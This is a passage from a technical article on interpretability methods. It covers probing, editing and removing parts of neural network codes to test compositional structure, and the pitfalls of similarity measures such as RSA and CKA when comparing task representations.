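With the vectors from the earlier example, "cats chase dogs" becomes (0, 2) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 0). Each coordinate is the sum of two cells of the TPR's grid, so the matrix W can convert the grid into Plate's code. A suitable matrix can do the same for any operation whose results are weighted sums of products of a filler coordinate and a role coordinate. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major proposals of this kind are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR.

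This makes the method more likely to detect any form of binding, but the conclusion less specific. A successful fit supports the claim that a code multiplies fillers by roles and adds the results. It doesn't show that the network computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't say that it does.

### Shared structure in a board-game network

A TPR can also serve as a probe, which reads a structure out of a code instead of rebuilding the code. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applies such a probe to OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello. The model receives only the list of moves, yet linear probes can recover the contents of the board with 99% accuracy. Each of the 64 squares needs three directions, one for "empty", one for the pieces of the player about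 to move and one for the opponent's. An ordinary probe learns each square's directions independently, for a total of 192.

Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and the three possible contents as fillers. Their probe converts the network's code into a grid B and calculates a score for every square s and content c:

score = rₛ · B · f_c

All the squares share the same three filler vectors. With 52 coordinates for each square and two for each filler, the probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

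The ordinary linear probes can be recovered from this one by multiplying out its formula, which gives a single direction for each square and content. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with the ones that ordinary probes had learned separately. With 64 coordinates per square, they matched almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of shared structure because a probe that large can store the ordinary probes in a different arrangement. With 56 coordinates the probe is too small to do that, and the cosine similarities were still high, so the 192 directions have a good deal of structure in common.

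Any set of similar directions can be compressed to some extent, so Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary probes with a standard method that makes no assumptions about squares or contents. With about as many parameters as the TPR probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This supports the division into squares and contents, but the comparison favours the TPR probe because they trained it to read the board but only truncated the ordinary probes, which might have done better with further training.

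The TPR probe also requires the analyst to know the structure in advance. It reads only the board, so the rest of the code could have any form. Lee and colleagues therefore don't claim that OthelloGPT itself stores the board as a TPR.

They did find signs that the square vectors reflect something in the network. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, although the probe's design doesn't specify which squares are adjacent. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for a probe trained on artificial codes in which every combination of square and content had its own random vector. The board layout reflected in the vectors therefore comes partly from the positions that occur in real games, where neighbouring squares tend to have related contents,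 and partly from OthelloGPT's own codes.

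## Editing one part of a code to see whether the output follows

If fitted codes can replace a network's own codes without changing its output, they contain all the information the network needs, but they may also contain information it never uses. Suppose a list-reversing network stores every letter twice, once in a part of the code that its decoder uses and once in a part that the decoder does not use. A TPR would fit both copies, and a probe could recover the letters from either. Soulos and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks got a task wrong even though a probe could recover the information they needed.

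To find out which parts of a code the network uses, an analyst can change one part, predict how the output should change, and check. If the code contains a copy of a letter that the network ignores, changing only that copy would have no effect. Editing one part is also a more demanding test than replacing the whole code, because the output has to change to one particular new answer.

### Constituent surgery

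Soulos and colleagues introduced a way to edit one filler–role pair at a time, which they named constituent surgery:

1. Fit a TPR to the network's codes, which gives a vector for every filler–role pair.
2. Run the encoder on an input and take its real code.
3. Subtract the fitted vector of one pair and add the fitted vector of another.
4. Give the edited code to the rest of the network, with no further training.
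5. Compare the output with the correct output for the edited input.

Suppose a network reverses Q M Z into Z M Q, and we want it to behave as if the last letter of the input were U. Its code for Q M Z is (2.1, 0.4). The fitted vectors are (0.5, −1.0) for Z in third place and (1.5, 0.2) for U in third place. The edited code is

(2.1, 0.4) − (0.5, −1.0) + (1.5, 0.2) = (3.1, 1.6).

If the network's codes have the structure of the TPR, the edited code should be close to its real code for Q M U, and the decoder should produce U M Q. The edit changes both coordinates, so the method doesn't require a single coordinate to store the third letter.

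The edit starts from the real code, so it keeps whatever the TPR failed to fit. If that remainder still encodes the Z in a form the decoder can read, the decoder might still produce Z after the edit. A test on a fitted code can't reveal this problem because the fitted code leaves the remainder out.

Editing one part of a code doesn't test whether the network combines letters and positions systematically. The previous section described a network that gave each letter–position pair its own random vector. Its codes are sums of those vectors, so swapping one vector for another should change its output to match too. Only the test on missing pairs can rule out such a code.

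### From SCAN commands to lists and sentences

Soulos and colleagues first used surgery on their recurrent network that translated SCAN commands into actions. In the code for "jump opposite left", they replaced "opposite" with "around". The output correctly changed from two left turns and a jump to alternating left turns and jumps. They swapped only words of the same grammatical category, and did not replace "and" or "after" because these words affect the roles of many others.

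A word's role in this network depends on the rest of the command, so changing one word can require editing several pairs. For example, "opposite" has role 8 in "jump opposite left twice" but role 34 in "jump opposite left thrice", so an analyst who changes "twice" to "thrice" must also change the role of "opposite".

The researchers also made several edits in a row. Starting from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", they changed five words to reach "look right thrice after walk around right thrice", and the network produced the correct actions at every step. Long chains of edits remained highly accurate across the test commands, although errors in the fitted vectors could add up.

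In 2026, McCoy and colleagues edited parts of the codes in their networks that copied, reversed and interleaved lists. In the feedforward, recurrent and bottleneck transformer networks, the outputs followed the edits with near-perfect accuracy. The researchers left out the ordinary transformers because each of their vectors holds a single letter, so an edit would overwrite the whole vector.

They then edited the vectors at full stops in seven language models to replace one noun in a five-word list or a two-clause sentence. The edited codes could be decoded almost as accurately as the unedited ones. As before, though, newly trained decoders did the decoding, rather than the language models themselves.

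### Edits in GPT-OSS

Stronger evidence comes from the six tasks that GPT-OSS performed itself. In the best-fitting role scheme for these tasks, each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, so changing one word affects many vectors. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors at every token from "spy" through the full stop, in every layer. At each token, they subtracted the vector used there to encode "spy" as the subject noun and added the corresponding vector for "astronaut".

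The experiment covered 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was the 0.903 mentioned in the first section. Some edits changed a filler. In arithmetic, for instance, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Other edits kept the filler but changed its role.

| Edit | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | Filler | 0.98 |
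| Replace a letter in a Python list | Filler | 0.99 |
| Change how many times a function repeats a list | Filler | 1.00 |
| Change which function the program calls | Filler | 0.95 |
| Change which list the function receives | Filler | 0.96 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | Role | 0.98 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | Role | 0.95 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Role | 0.98 |
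| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | Role | 0.89 |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | Role | 0.96 |

The last three edits come from the task of putting sentences into the present tense. After the adjective edit, GPT-OSS should treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving a relative clause can also require changing the form of its verb, which has to agree with the new noun.

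Nine of these ten scores are above the overall average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well. The edits may not be the cause of the whole shortfall, since GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the syllogisms even with its own codes.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the word they wanted to change. When they changed a filler, this generally worked almost as well as editing all the affected tokens. So although later vectors contain traces of "spy", GPT-OSS seems to depend mainly on the vector at the word itself. Accuracy dropped substantially when they changed a role, so information about structure seems to be spread over more tokens than information about which word is present.

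The full edits change every layer, so GPT-OSS doesn't have to compute their consequences from the first layer onwards. The edits' success shows that the model's answer depends on the edited structure, but gives little evidence about how the network builds that structure.

### Sentence structure or word order

Moving an adjective from one noun to another changes both its grammatical role and its place in the word order. Bidirectional roles, which record only word order, had fitted GPT-OSS's codes almost as well as grammatical roles on the sentence tasks, so the edits might have worked by changing word order alone. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits such as these:

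- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but in the first it moves out of a phrase that describes the subject and into the object, while in the second it moves out of the object and into a phrase that describes the object. The edit vector made for one sentence should work on the other if only word order matters, and should fail if grammatical roles matter.

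The table gives the accuracy of each edit on its own sentence type and on the other type. The first number in each cell is for sentences with a phrase or clause attached to the subject, and the second is for sentences with one attached to the object.

| Task and structure | Direction of move | Matching edit | Edit from the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
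| Passive, prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passive, relative clause | Later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive, relative clause | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| Present tense, prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Present tense, prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Present tense, relative clause | Later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
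| Present tense, relative clause | Earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

The wrong edit worked about 14% of the time on average, compared with 99% for the matching one. This is much better evidence for grammatical roles than the accuracy of the fitted codes was. Sentences with relative clauses, in the last row, are a partial exception because the wrong edit succeeded in up to 61% of cases. Word order may partly explain this, or the fitted vectors for the two pairs of roles may be similar.

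### Removing part of a network

Another approach edits the network's weights instead of its codes. If a network has learned to do a task in parts, removing the weights that do one part should leave the rest intact. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested this with puzzles in which a network had to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the puzzle by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning a single template for the combination.

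After training a network on the puzzles, they froze its weights and learned a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask so that the remaining subnetwork could judge "inside" regardless of whether the shapes touched, using as few weights as possible. They then tested the subnetwork on puzzles where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and on others where it broke only the "touching" rule. If the network handles the two rules separately, the subnetwork should do better on the first kind, and removing it from the full network should harm "inside" more than "touching".

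They ran similar tests on the number of shapes in an image, and on subject-verb and pronoun-antecedent agreement in sentences. The image networks were ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and the language network was BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer. They excluded a vision transformer because it never reached their threshold of 90% accuracy on any of the puzzles. The table shows how many of the tested parts gave a statistically significant difference.

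| Network | Parts tested | Subnetwork specialized | Removal had a specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The subnetworks' success is weak evidence by itself, because training a mask can create a solution that the original network didn't use. The researchers also tried 24 settings for each mask and kept the one that produced the subnetwork whose removal had the most specific effect on validation data. They therefore repeated the experiment on networks with random weights. The three ResNet50 results in which removal had no significant specific effect were no different from those for a random network. The other three ResNet50 results and the BERT-Small results differed from those for random networks.

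These networks often divided a task into parts, but not always. In one ResNet50 task that combined touching with the number of shapes, only touching seemed to have its own removable subnetwork. BERT-Small divided its tasks more consistently when it was pretrained on text, but pretraining made no clear difference to ResNet50. These findings concern how the weights divide a task. A network could have separate subnetworks for two properties without representing their combination as a sum or a TPR.

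### When a successful edit misleads

Activation patching, a common way to edit codes, copies all or part of a code from one run of the network into another. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to copy by adjusting a direction in the code until copying the component along that direction changes the output in the desired way. Researchers disagree about what success with DAS proves.

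Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can produce the right output even if the network doesn't normally use it. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so the output normally depends only on the third.

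Let the input be 1, so the code is (1, 0, 1), and copy parts of the code for 5, which is (5, 0, 5):

| What we copy | Edited code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The edit in the last row works because the direction mixes the first unit, which differs between the two codes, with the second, which can change the output. The edit gives the second unit a value it never normally has. We couldn't tell this direction from the third unit by the output alone.

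Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers copied codes between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100% means the preference disappeared, and a higher score means it reversed.

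Copying the values of all the hidden units in one feedforward layer scored −8%, but copying only a single direction learned by DAS scored 46.7%. The layer has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden code have no effect on the rest of the network. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions cut its score to 13.5%. If the model normally used this direction, removing a part that can't affect the output should have made little difference.

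A direction that DAS learned in the residual stream passed a similar test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Copying the whole residual-stream vector also had a large effect (123.6%). Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject learned directions in general, but they ask for evidence beyond the change in output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

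Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this problem in their three-unit example. If we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the misleading direction can take the place of the third unit, so which direction counts as the real one depends on the coordinates we choose. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the codes of different components, such as a feedforward layer and the residual stream.

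In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why copying a learned part of a code often has a larger effect than copying the whole. They prove that if a code is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. The sum is exact in the three-unit network. Copying the third unit and copying the misleading direction each raise the output by 4, while copying the remaining perpendicular direction lowers it by 4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of the code moves the output in the opposite direction.

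Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS directions on the last vector before the output in 14 models. Copying this whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole vector on almost all tasks. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it moved the answer three times as far as the whole vector did. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. At earlier layers, the usual objective also produced directions with significant effects where copying the whole vector had none.

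The training objective caused most of the excess, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument that training artifacts cause the apparent illusions. But this also means that a large effect is poor evidence that a learned direction is the one the network normally uses, as Makelov and colleagues had warned.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of any learned edit with the effect of copying the whole code at the same place. This comparison is less exact at a single token, because other tokens can carry some of the same information. Tanyel and Ayvaz used film reviews that differed in two words, and copying the vector at either word in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

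### Controls for constituent surgery

Constituent surgery is less vulnerable to this problem because its vectors are fitted to the codes, and the fitting doesn't reward a large effect on the output. In the three-unit network, the real codes for 1 and 5 differ by (4, 0, 4), so an edit based on an accurate fit would leave the second unit at 0. An inaccurate fit could still change it. Editing some tokens but not others could also create a combination of codes that no real input would produce.

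The analyst can check for this by measuring whether the edited code is close to the network's real code for the edited input, much as Zhang and McCoy did with their equations for recurrent networks. Even an accurate edit may change more than the network uses. If a code contains two copies of each letter, the edit changes both, so its success shows only that the network uses at least one of them.

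Other controls test whether a less specific change would have worked as well. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the code. This control matters most when the score measures a gradual change, as in Levinson's steering experiment on Gemma, where a random group of features scored not far below the best candidate. A random disturbance is much less likely to turn Z M Q into exactly U M Q, or to move a relative clause and correct its verb. An edit with the wrong role is a harder comparison in these cases, because it can move the right word by the right distance and still be wrong.

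Testing an untrained network shows how much of the structure was there before training. Such a network usually can't do the task, so the analyst has to train a new decoder for its codes. Some structure needs no training, since a TPR fitted the codes of the encoder with a random vector for every letter–position pair, which was never trained. Some of the structure at the full stops, where new decoders also read the codes, could likewise have been there before training. Running the edits on untrained copies of the seven language models would show how much.

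## How to compare the codes of related tasks

The edits in the previous section changed the parts of an input while the network kept doing the same task. Tasks can have parts too. Copying a list in upper case shares one part with copying it in lower case and another with reversing it in upper case. A network with a compositional code for tasks would build the codes for all these combinations from the same few vectors, such as one for "reverse" and one for "upper case". To test this, an analyst needs one code for each task and a way to compare the codes.

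### One code for each task

The usual method starts from prompts that contain worked examples of a task:

1. Write many prompts for each task, all with the same format, the same number of examples and the same range of words.
2. Run the network on every prompt and record the hidden state at one layer and one position, usually the last token.
3. Average these hidden states for each task.
4. Subtract the average over all the tasks.

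Averaging removes what differs from prompt to prompt, such as the letters in a particular list. Subtracting the overall average removes what all the tasks share. The result keeps anything else that is constant within a task, even if it isn't part of the task. For example, if the upper-case prompts are longer than the others, their codes may reflect the length.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a task vector as this centred average for very long contexts, and set out when it captures the task properly. The hidden state h should approach a sum,

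h ≈ μ + θ + ν,

where μ is the overall average, θ is the task vector and ν is a vector for the current token. If this holds, linear probes and several other methods recover the same task vectors. If the effect of the task depends on the current token, the average hides that dependence. The conditions broke down in small transformers when the hidden task was a string of 20 balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, since no short window of recent tokens summarizes such a string.

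Short prompts cause a different problem because they can leave several tasks possible. Yan and colleagues expect the hidden state in such cases to be close to a weighted average of those tasks' vectors. For example, a prompt that turns "level" into "level" fits both copying and reversing, so codes taken from such prompts would look more alike than the two task vectors are.

Centring also makes the codes add up to zero, so with only two tasks, the codes are exact opposites whatever the network does. With four codes of equal length, the cosines between them average −1/3, so a cosine of zero doesn't mean that two tasks are unrelated.

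Another method uses attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from other positions and add it to the residual stream. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compare two ways of choosing a few heads and adding up their outputs at the last token. The first chooses the heads with the largest effect on the answer. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ends with "clean". In a scrambled version, "house" and "eagle" replace "hot" and "big", so the examples no longer show opposites. The researchers insert a head's average output from intact prompts into the scrambled run and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. The summed outputs of the heads that raise it most are called a function vector.

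The other method is to choose the heads whose outputs are most similar across prompts that share a concept, whatever the prompts' format. The sum of these outputs is called a concept vector. The two methods choose almost entirely different heads.

Summing the outputs of only a few attention heads leaves out much of the information about individual words, but it also leaves out anything that the other heads and the feedforward layers contribute. Heads chosen because they group prompts by task will give similar codes to prompts for the same task, so the analyst should measure similarity on prompts that were not used to choose the heads.

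### Measures of similarity

Suppose that a network has these codes for the four tasks, before centring:

| | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | (0, 0) | (0, 1.2) |
| Reverse | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.3) |

The code (0, 0) has no direction, so we subtract the average code, (0.625, 0.625), from every code before calculating cosine similarities. The cosines then range from −0.17 to 0.24 for tasks that share a part, and from −0.99 to −0.96 for tasks that share none. Some related tasks have negative cosines, but their codes are all far more alike than those of unrelated tasks.

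Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares whole patterns of similarity:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of codes, using cosines or distances.
2. Write down the pattern that a hypothesis predicts, such as 1 for pairs of tasks that share a part and 0 for the others.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two, which uses only the order of the values.

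In the example, the four pairs that share a part are 1.00, 1.20, 1.39 and 1.50 apart, and the two that share none are 1.56 and 1.98 apart. The order is as predicted, but RSA gives only 0.83 because the prediction has just two values and the six distances all differ. To compare two networks, the analyst correlates their patterns. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that this comparison depends only on the distances between codes within each network.

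Topographic similarity is the correlation between the distances among codes and the distances among the structures they represent. Andreas attributes it to Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby, who introduced it in 2006 to study the evolution of language. If the distance between two tasks is the number of parts in which they differ, the ordinary correlation in the example is 0.76.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It compares two sets of codes for the same inputs or tasks. The analyst centres each set and calculates the dot product of every pair of codes, including each code with itself. A dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of codes i and j in the first set, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the second, then

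CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, one for each set of codes, and it runs from 0 to 1. The second set can come from another layer, another network or a hypothesis. For example, the corners of a square would be a perfectly additive code, and comparing our four codes with them gives a CKA of 0.95.

| Measure | Changes that don't affect it |
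|---|---|
| Cosine | Rotating all the codes; changing the length of any code |
| RSA on distances | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling all the codes; any change that keeps the distances in the same order |
| Topographic similarity | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling all the codes |
| Linear CKA | Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling all the codes |

Stretching the codes in one direction can change all four. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity. They prove that if no reversible linear transformation can change a measure, it can't distinguish between sets of codes that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. A comparison of four tasks in a network with thousands of dimensions has far more dimensions than inputs.

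However, stretching a code does not change whether it is additive, because a stretched parallelogram is still a parallelogram. Two equally additive codes can therefore have very different similarity scores.

### Why similarity is weaker evidence than a parallelogram

If the four codes were additive, they would form a parallelogram. Addition predicts (1, 0) + (0, 1.2) − (0, 0) = (1, 1.2) for reversing in upper case, but the actual code is (1.5, 1.3), about 0.51 away. Changing from "copy" to "reverse" moves the code by 1 in lower case but by about 1.5 in upper case. The similarity pattern did not show this departure from additivity, even though it was in exactly the predicted order.

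A much less additive code can do even better on similarity:

| | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | (−1, −1, 0.9) | (−1, 1, −0.9) |
| Reverse | (1, −1, −0.9) | (1, 1, 0.9) |

The first coordinate depends on the operation, the second on the case, and the third on the combination of the two. The codes of two tasks are 2.69 apart if the tasks share an operation or a case, and 2.83 apart if they share neither. Predicting the code for reversing in upper case by addition gives (1, 1, −2.7), which is 3.6 from the real code, a larger distance than that between any two of the real codes.

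| Score | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CKA with a square | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Distance by which addition misses | 0.51 | 3.60 |
| Squared error of addition, divided by that of guessing the average of the other three codes | 0.18 | 2.59 |

RSA and topographic similarity are both higher for the second code, even though addition does worse on it than guessing the average. The value 2.59 is only a little below the 3 or so we would expect from random codes.

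The miss can be calculated from the distances themselves. Its square equals the sum of the squared distances between the four pairs of tasks that share a part, minus the sum of the squared distances between the other two pairs. For the first code, this gives 6.64 − 6.38 = 0.26, or 0.51². RSA can't detect the miss because it uses only the order of the distances.

With only four tasks, a perfect order is also easy to get by chance. We can assign the four labels to the codes in 24 ways. In eight of them, the same two pairs of codes stand for tasks with nothing in common, so shuffling the labels of either code gives a perfect order one time in three.

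The parallelogram test has the same limit under shuffling, but the size of the miss provides further evidence. For the first code, the miss is 0.51 with the correct labels and 2.50 and 2.55 with the two wrong arrangements. More tasks would help both tests by allowing more arrangements. Six tasks made from two operations and three styles allow 60, and nine tasks made from three of each allow 5,040.

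### What low reconstruction error implies about distance

Andreas proves that a low tree reconstruction error (TRE) limits how far apart codes can be. The distance between structures in this result is the tree edit distance Δ, which counts the parts an editor would have to replace, add or remove to turn one tree into the other. Three conditions apply:

- The vectors of any two parts are at most 1 apart.
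- Each part's vector is at most 1 away from zero, or from whatever vector has no effect under the composition function.
- Combining parts never creates extra distance, so the distance between a \* b and c \* d is at most the distance from a to c plus the distance from b to d. Addition with ordinary distance meets this condition.

If every code is within ε of the code rebuilt from its parts, then for any two inputs x and x′ with trees d and d′,

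distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε.

This holds because we can get from the first real code to the second in three steps, passing through the rebuilt version of the first and then that of the second. The first and last steps are at most ε each. The middle step is at most Δ, since each replaced, added or removed part moves the rebuilt code by at most 1. With ε = 0.1, two of our tasks would be at most 1.2 apart if they share a part and at most 2.2 apart if they share none.

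The result sets no minimum distance, so unrelated tasks can still have similar codes. Suppose copying in lower case has the code (0, 0), "reverse" adds (0.5, 0), and "upper case" adds (−0.4, 0.3). These codes are perfectly additive and meet all three conditions. Yet the codes for copying in lower case and reversing in upper case, which share no part, are only 0.32 apart, while the codes for every pair of tasks that shares a part are 0.5 apart. Andreas gives the example of arithmetic expressions represented by their results, where 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 would have the same code.

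The inequality doesn't imply a low error either. If we multiply any set of codes by a small enough number, all the distances fall below 1 and the inequality holds with ε = 0, even for a lookup code.

### Shared formats, words and outputs

Two tasks may have similar codes because their prompts look alike. The best way to guard against this is to present every task in every format. Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations between words, such as opposites and translations, and presented each as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used RSA with one predicted pattern for shared relations and another for shared question types. The function vectors depended heavily on question type, which an experiment with a single format couldn't have revealed.

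The same method can test for other shared properties, provided they vary independently. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) also used patterns for the type of answer (a word or a letter), its language, and whether it appeared in the prompt. But in the paper's translation, opposite and category tasks, only the multiple-choice questions required a letter, and only they had the answer in the prompt. RSA therefore can't show whether the codes reflect the multiple-choice format, the letter answer, or the answer's presence in the prompt.

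Shared outputs are harder to rule out. The hidden state at the last token helps determine the next token, so the two upper-case tasks might have similar codes only because the network is about to write a capital letter. An analyst could add a task that produces capitals for another reason, such as forming an acronym. If its code is as close to the codes of the upper-case tasks as they are to each other, the similarity comes from the output. Using different letters for different tasks would show whether particular letters are responsible.

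Similar inputs can also make similarity scores misleadingly high. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) uses regression to remove the part of each network's similarity pattern predicted by the similarities between inputs. This correction helps most in shallow layers, possibly because the similarity pattern in deeper layers isn't simply the input similarities plus something else. For deeper layers, the paper suggests removing the previous layer's similarity pattern instead.

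Estimation can also create false similarities between codes. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found this in brain imaging, where researchers often estimate a pattern of activity for each condition by regression and then compare the estimates. For language models, averaging over the same lists of words in every task could have a similar effect, because the codes would share whatever the averaging did not remove. Using separate words for each task avoids this. Comparing two codes for the same task, each estimated from half of the prompts, shows how much of the variation is noise.

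### When a few directions dominate

Large distances count for more than small ones in most similarity measures, so a few extreme codes or directions can determine the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered two identical sets of codes and moved a single code in one set steadily further away. CKA falls towards a value roughly proportional to one over the number of codes, although all the other codes still match perfectly. They also showed that moving a whole group of codes in a direction that has no effect on the next layer can greatly reduce CKA.

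*Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly concludes that, under RSA, variation irrelevant to the task can make networks with the same function appear arbitrarily different. An analyst should therefore check whether leaving out the most extreme codes or the leading principal components changes the score. Rescaling every direction to have the same variance is riskier because it gives noise as much weight as signal.

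A direction can also dominate because its feature was easy to learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 binary digits (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Representation Biases*, 2026).

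This badly distorted the RSA results. Networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property didn't even look particularly similar to each other. The researchers attribute this partly to the many different ways to compute a complicated property, which lead to different codes.

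The gap narrowed when training started with the hard property, but the easy one still explained more variance. Properties present in only 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformer decoders, Lampinen and colleagues found that properties reported earlier in the output tended to explain more variance, as did those with many possible answers. For instance, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

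Suppose the code for our four tasks is perfectly additive, the effects of case and operation are perpendicular, and case explains ten times as much variance as operation. If changing the case moves the code by 1, changing the operation moves it by about 0.32. Tasks that share only the operation are 1 apart, and tasks that share nothing are 1.05 apart. A little noise could make the first distance larger than the second, and the analyst might conclude that the network has no code for "reverse".

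Subtraction avoids the problem because any constant effect of case cancels out, however large it is. The vector from copying to reversing in lower case should match the one in upper case. In the first of our two codes, these vectors are (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.998. In the second, they are (2, 0, −1.8) and (2, 0, 1.8), with a cosine of only 0.10. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so the analyst should report any difference in length separately.

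Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better measure alone can solve these problems. They found similar biases with cosine similarity, and note that noise would dominate a measure that ignored variance altogether. Editing the code can confirm that a part matters, but analysts usually use the same tools to choose what to edit, so they may never test a weakly represented part.

They also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step can be perfectly systematic even though the codes look unstructured to anyone without the key. Such schemes are slow, and there is no evidence that ordinary networks use them, but they show that a computation can be compositional even when the codes for related tasks are dissimilar.

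### Dimensions, layers and chance

Even random codes can have a high CKA. In thousands of dimensions, four random codes are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two such sets have almost the same table of dot products and a CKA close to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show more generally in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the CKA of unrelated codes grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that CKA can be spuriously high for this reason.

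Gröger and colleagues correct for it by shuffling:

1. Calculate the similarity score for the real codes.
2. Shuffle which code in the second set goes with which in the first, and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.
4. Find the threshold τ that at most 5% of scores would exceed if the two sets were unrelated. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

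The shuffle test must also account for the choice of layer. The highest score across many layers will be high even if none of the scores reflects a real similarity. An analyst who reports the best layer must therefore find the best layer in every shuffle too, using the same shuffled order for all layers. Choosing the layer beforehand is simpler. Yan and colleagues found task information concentrated in the middle layers of 12 pretrained models, so those layers are a reasonable choice.

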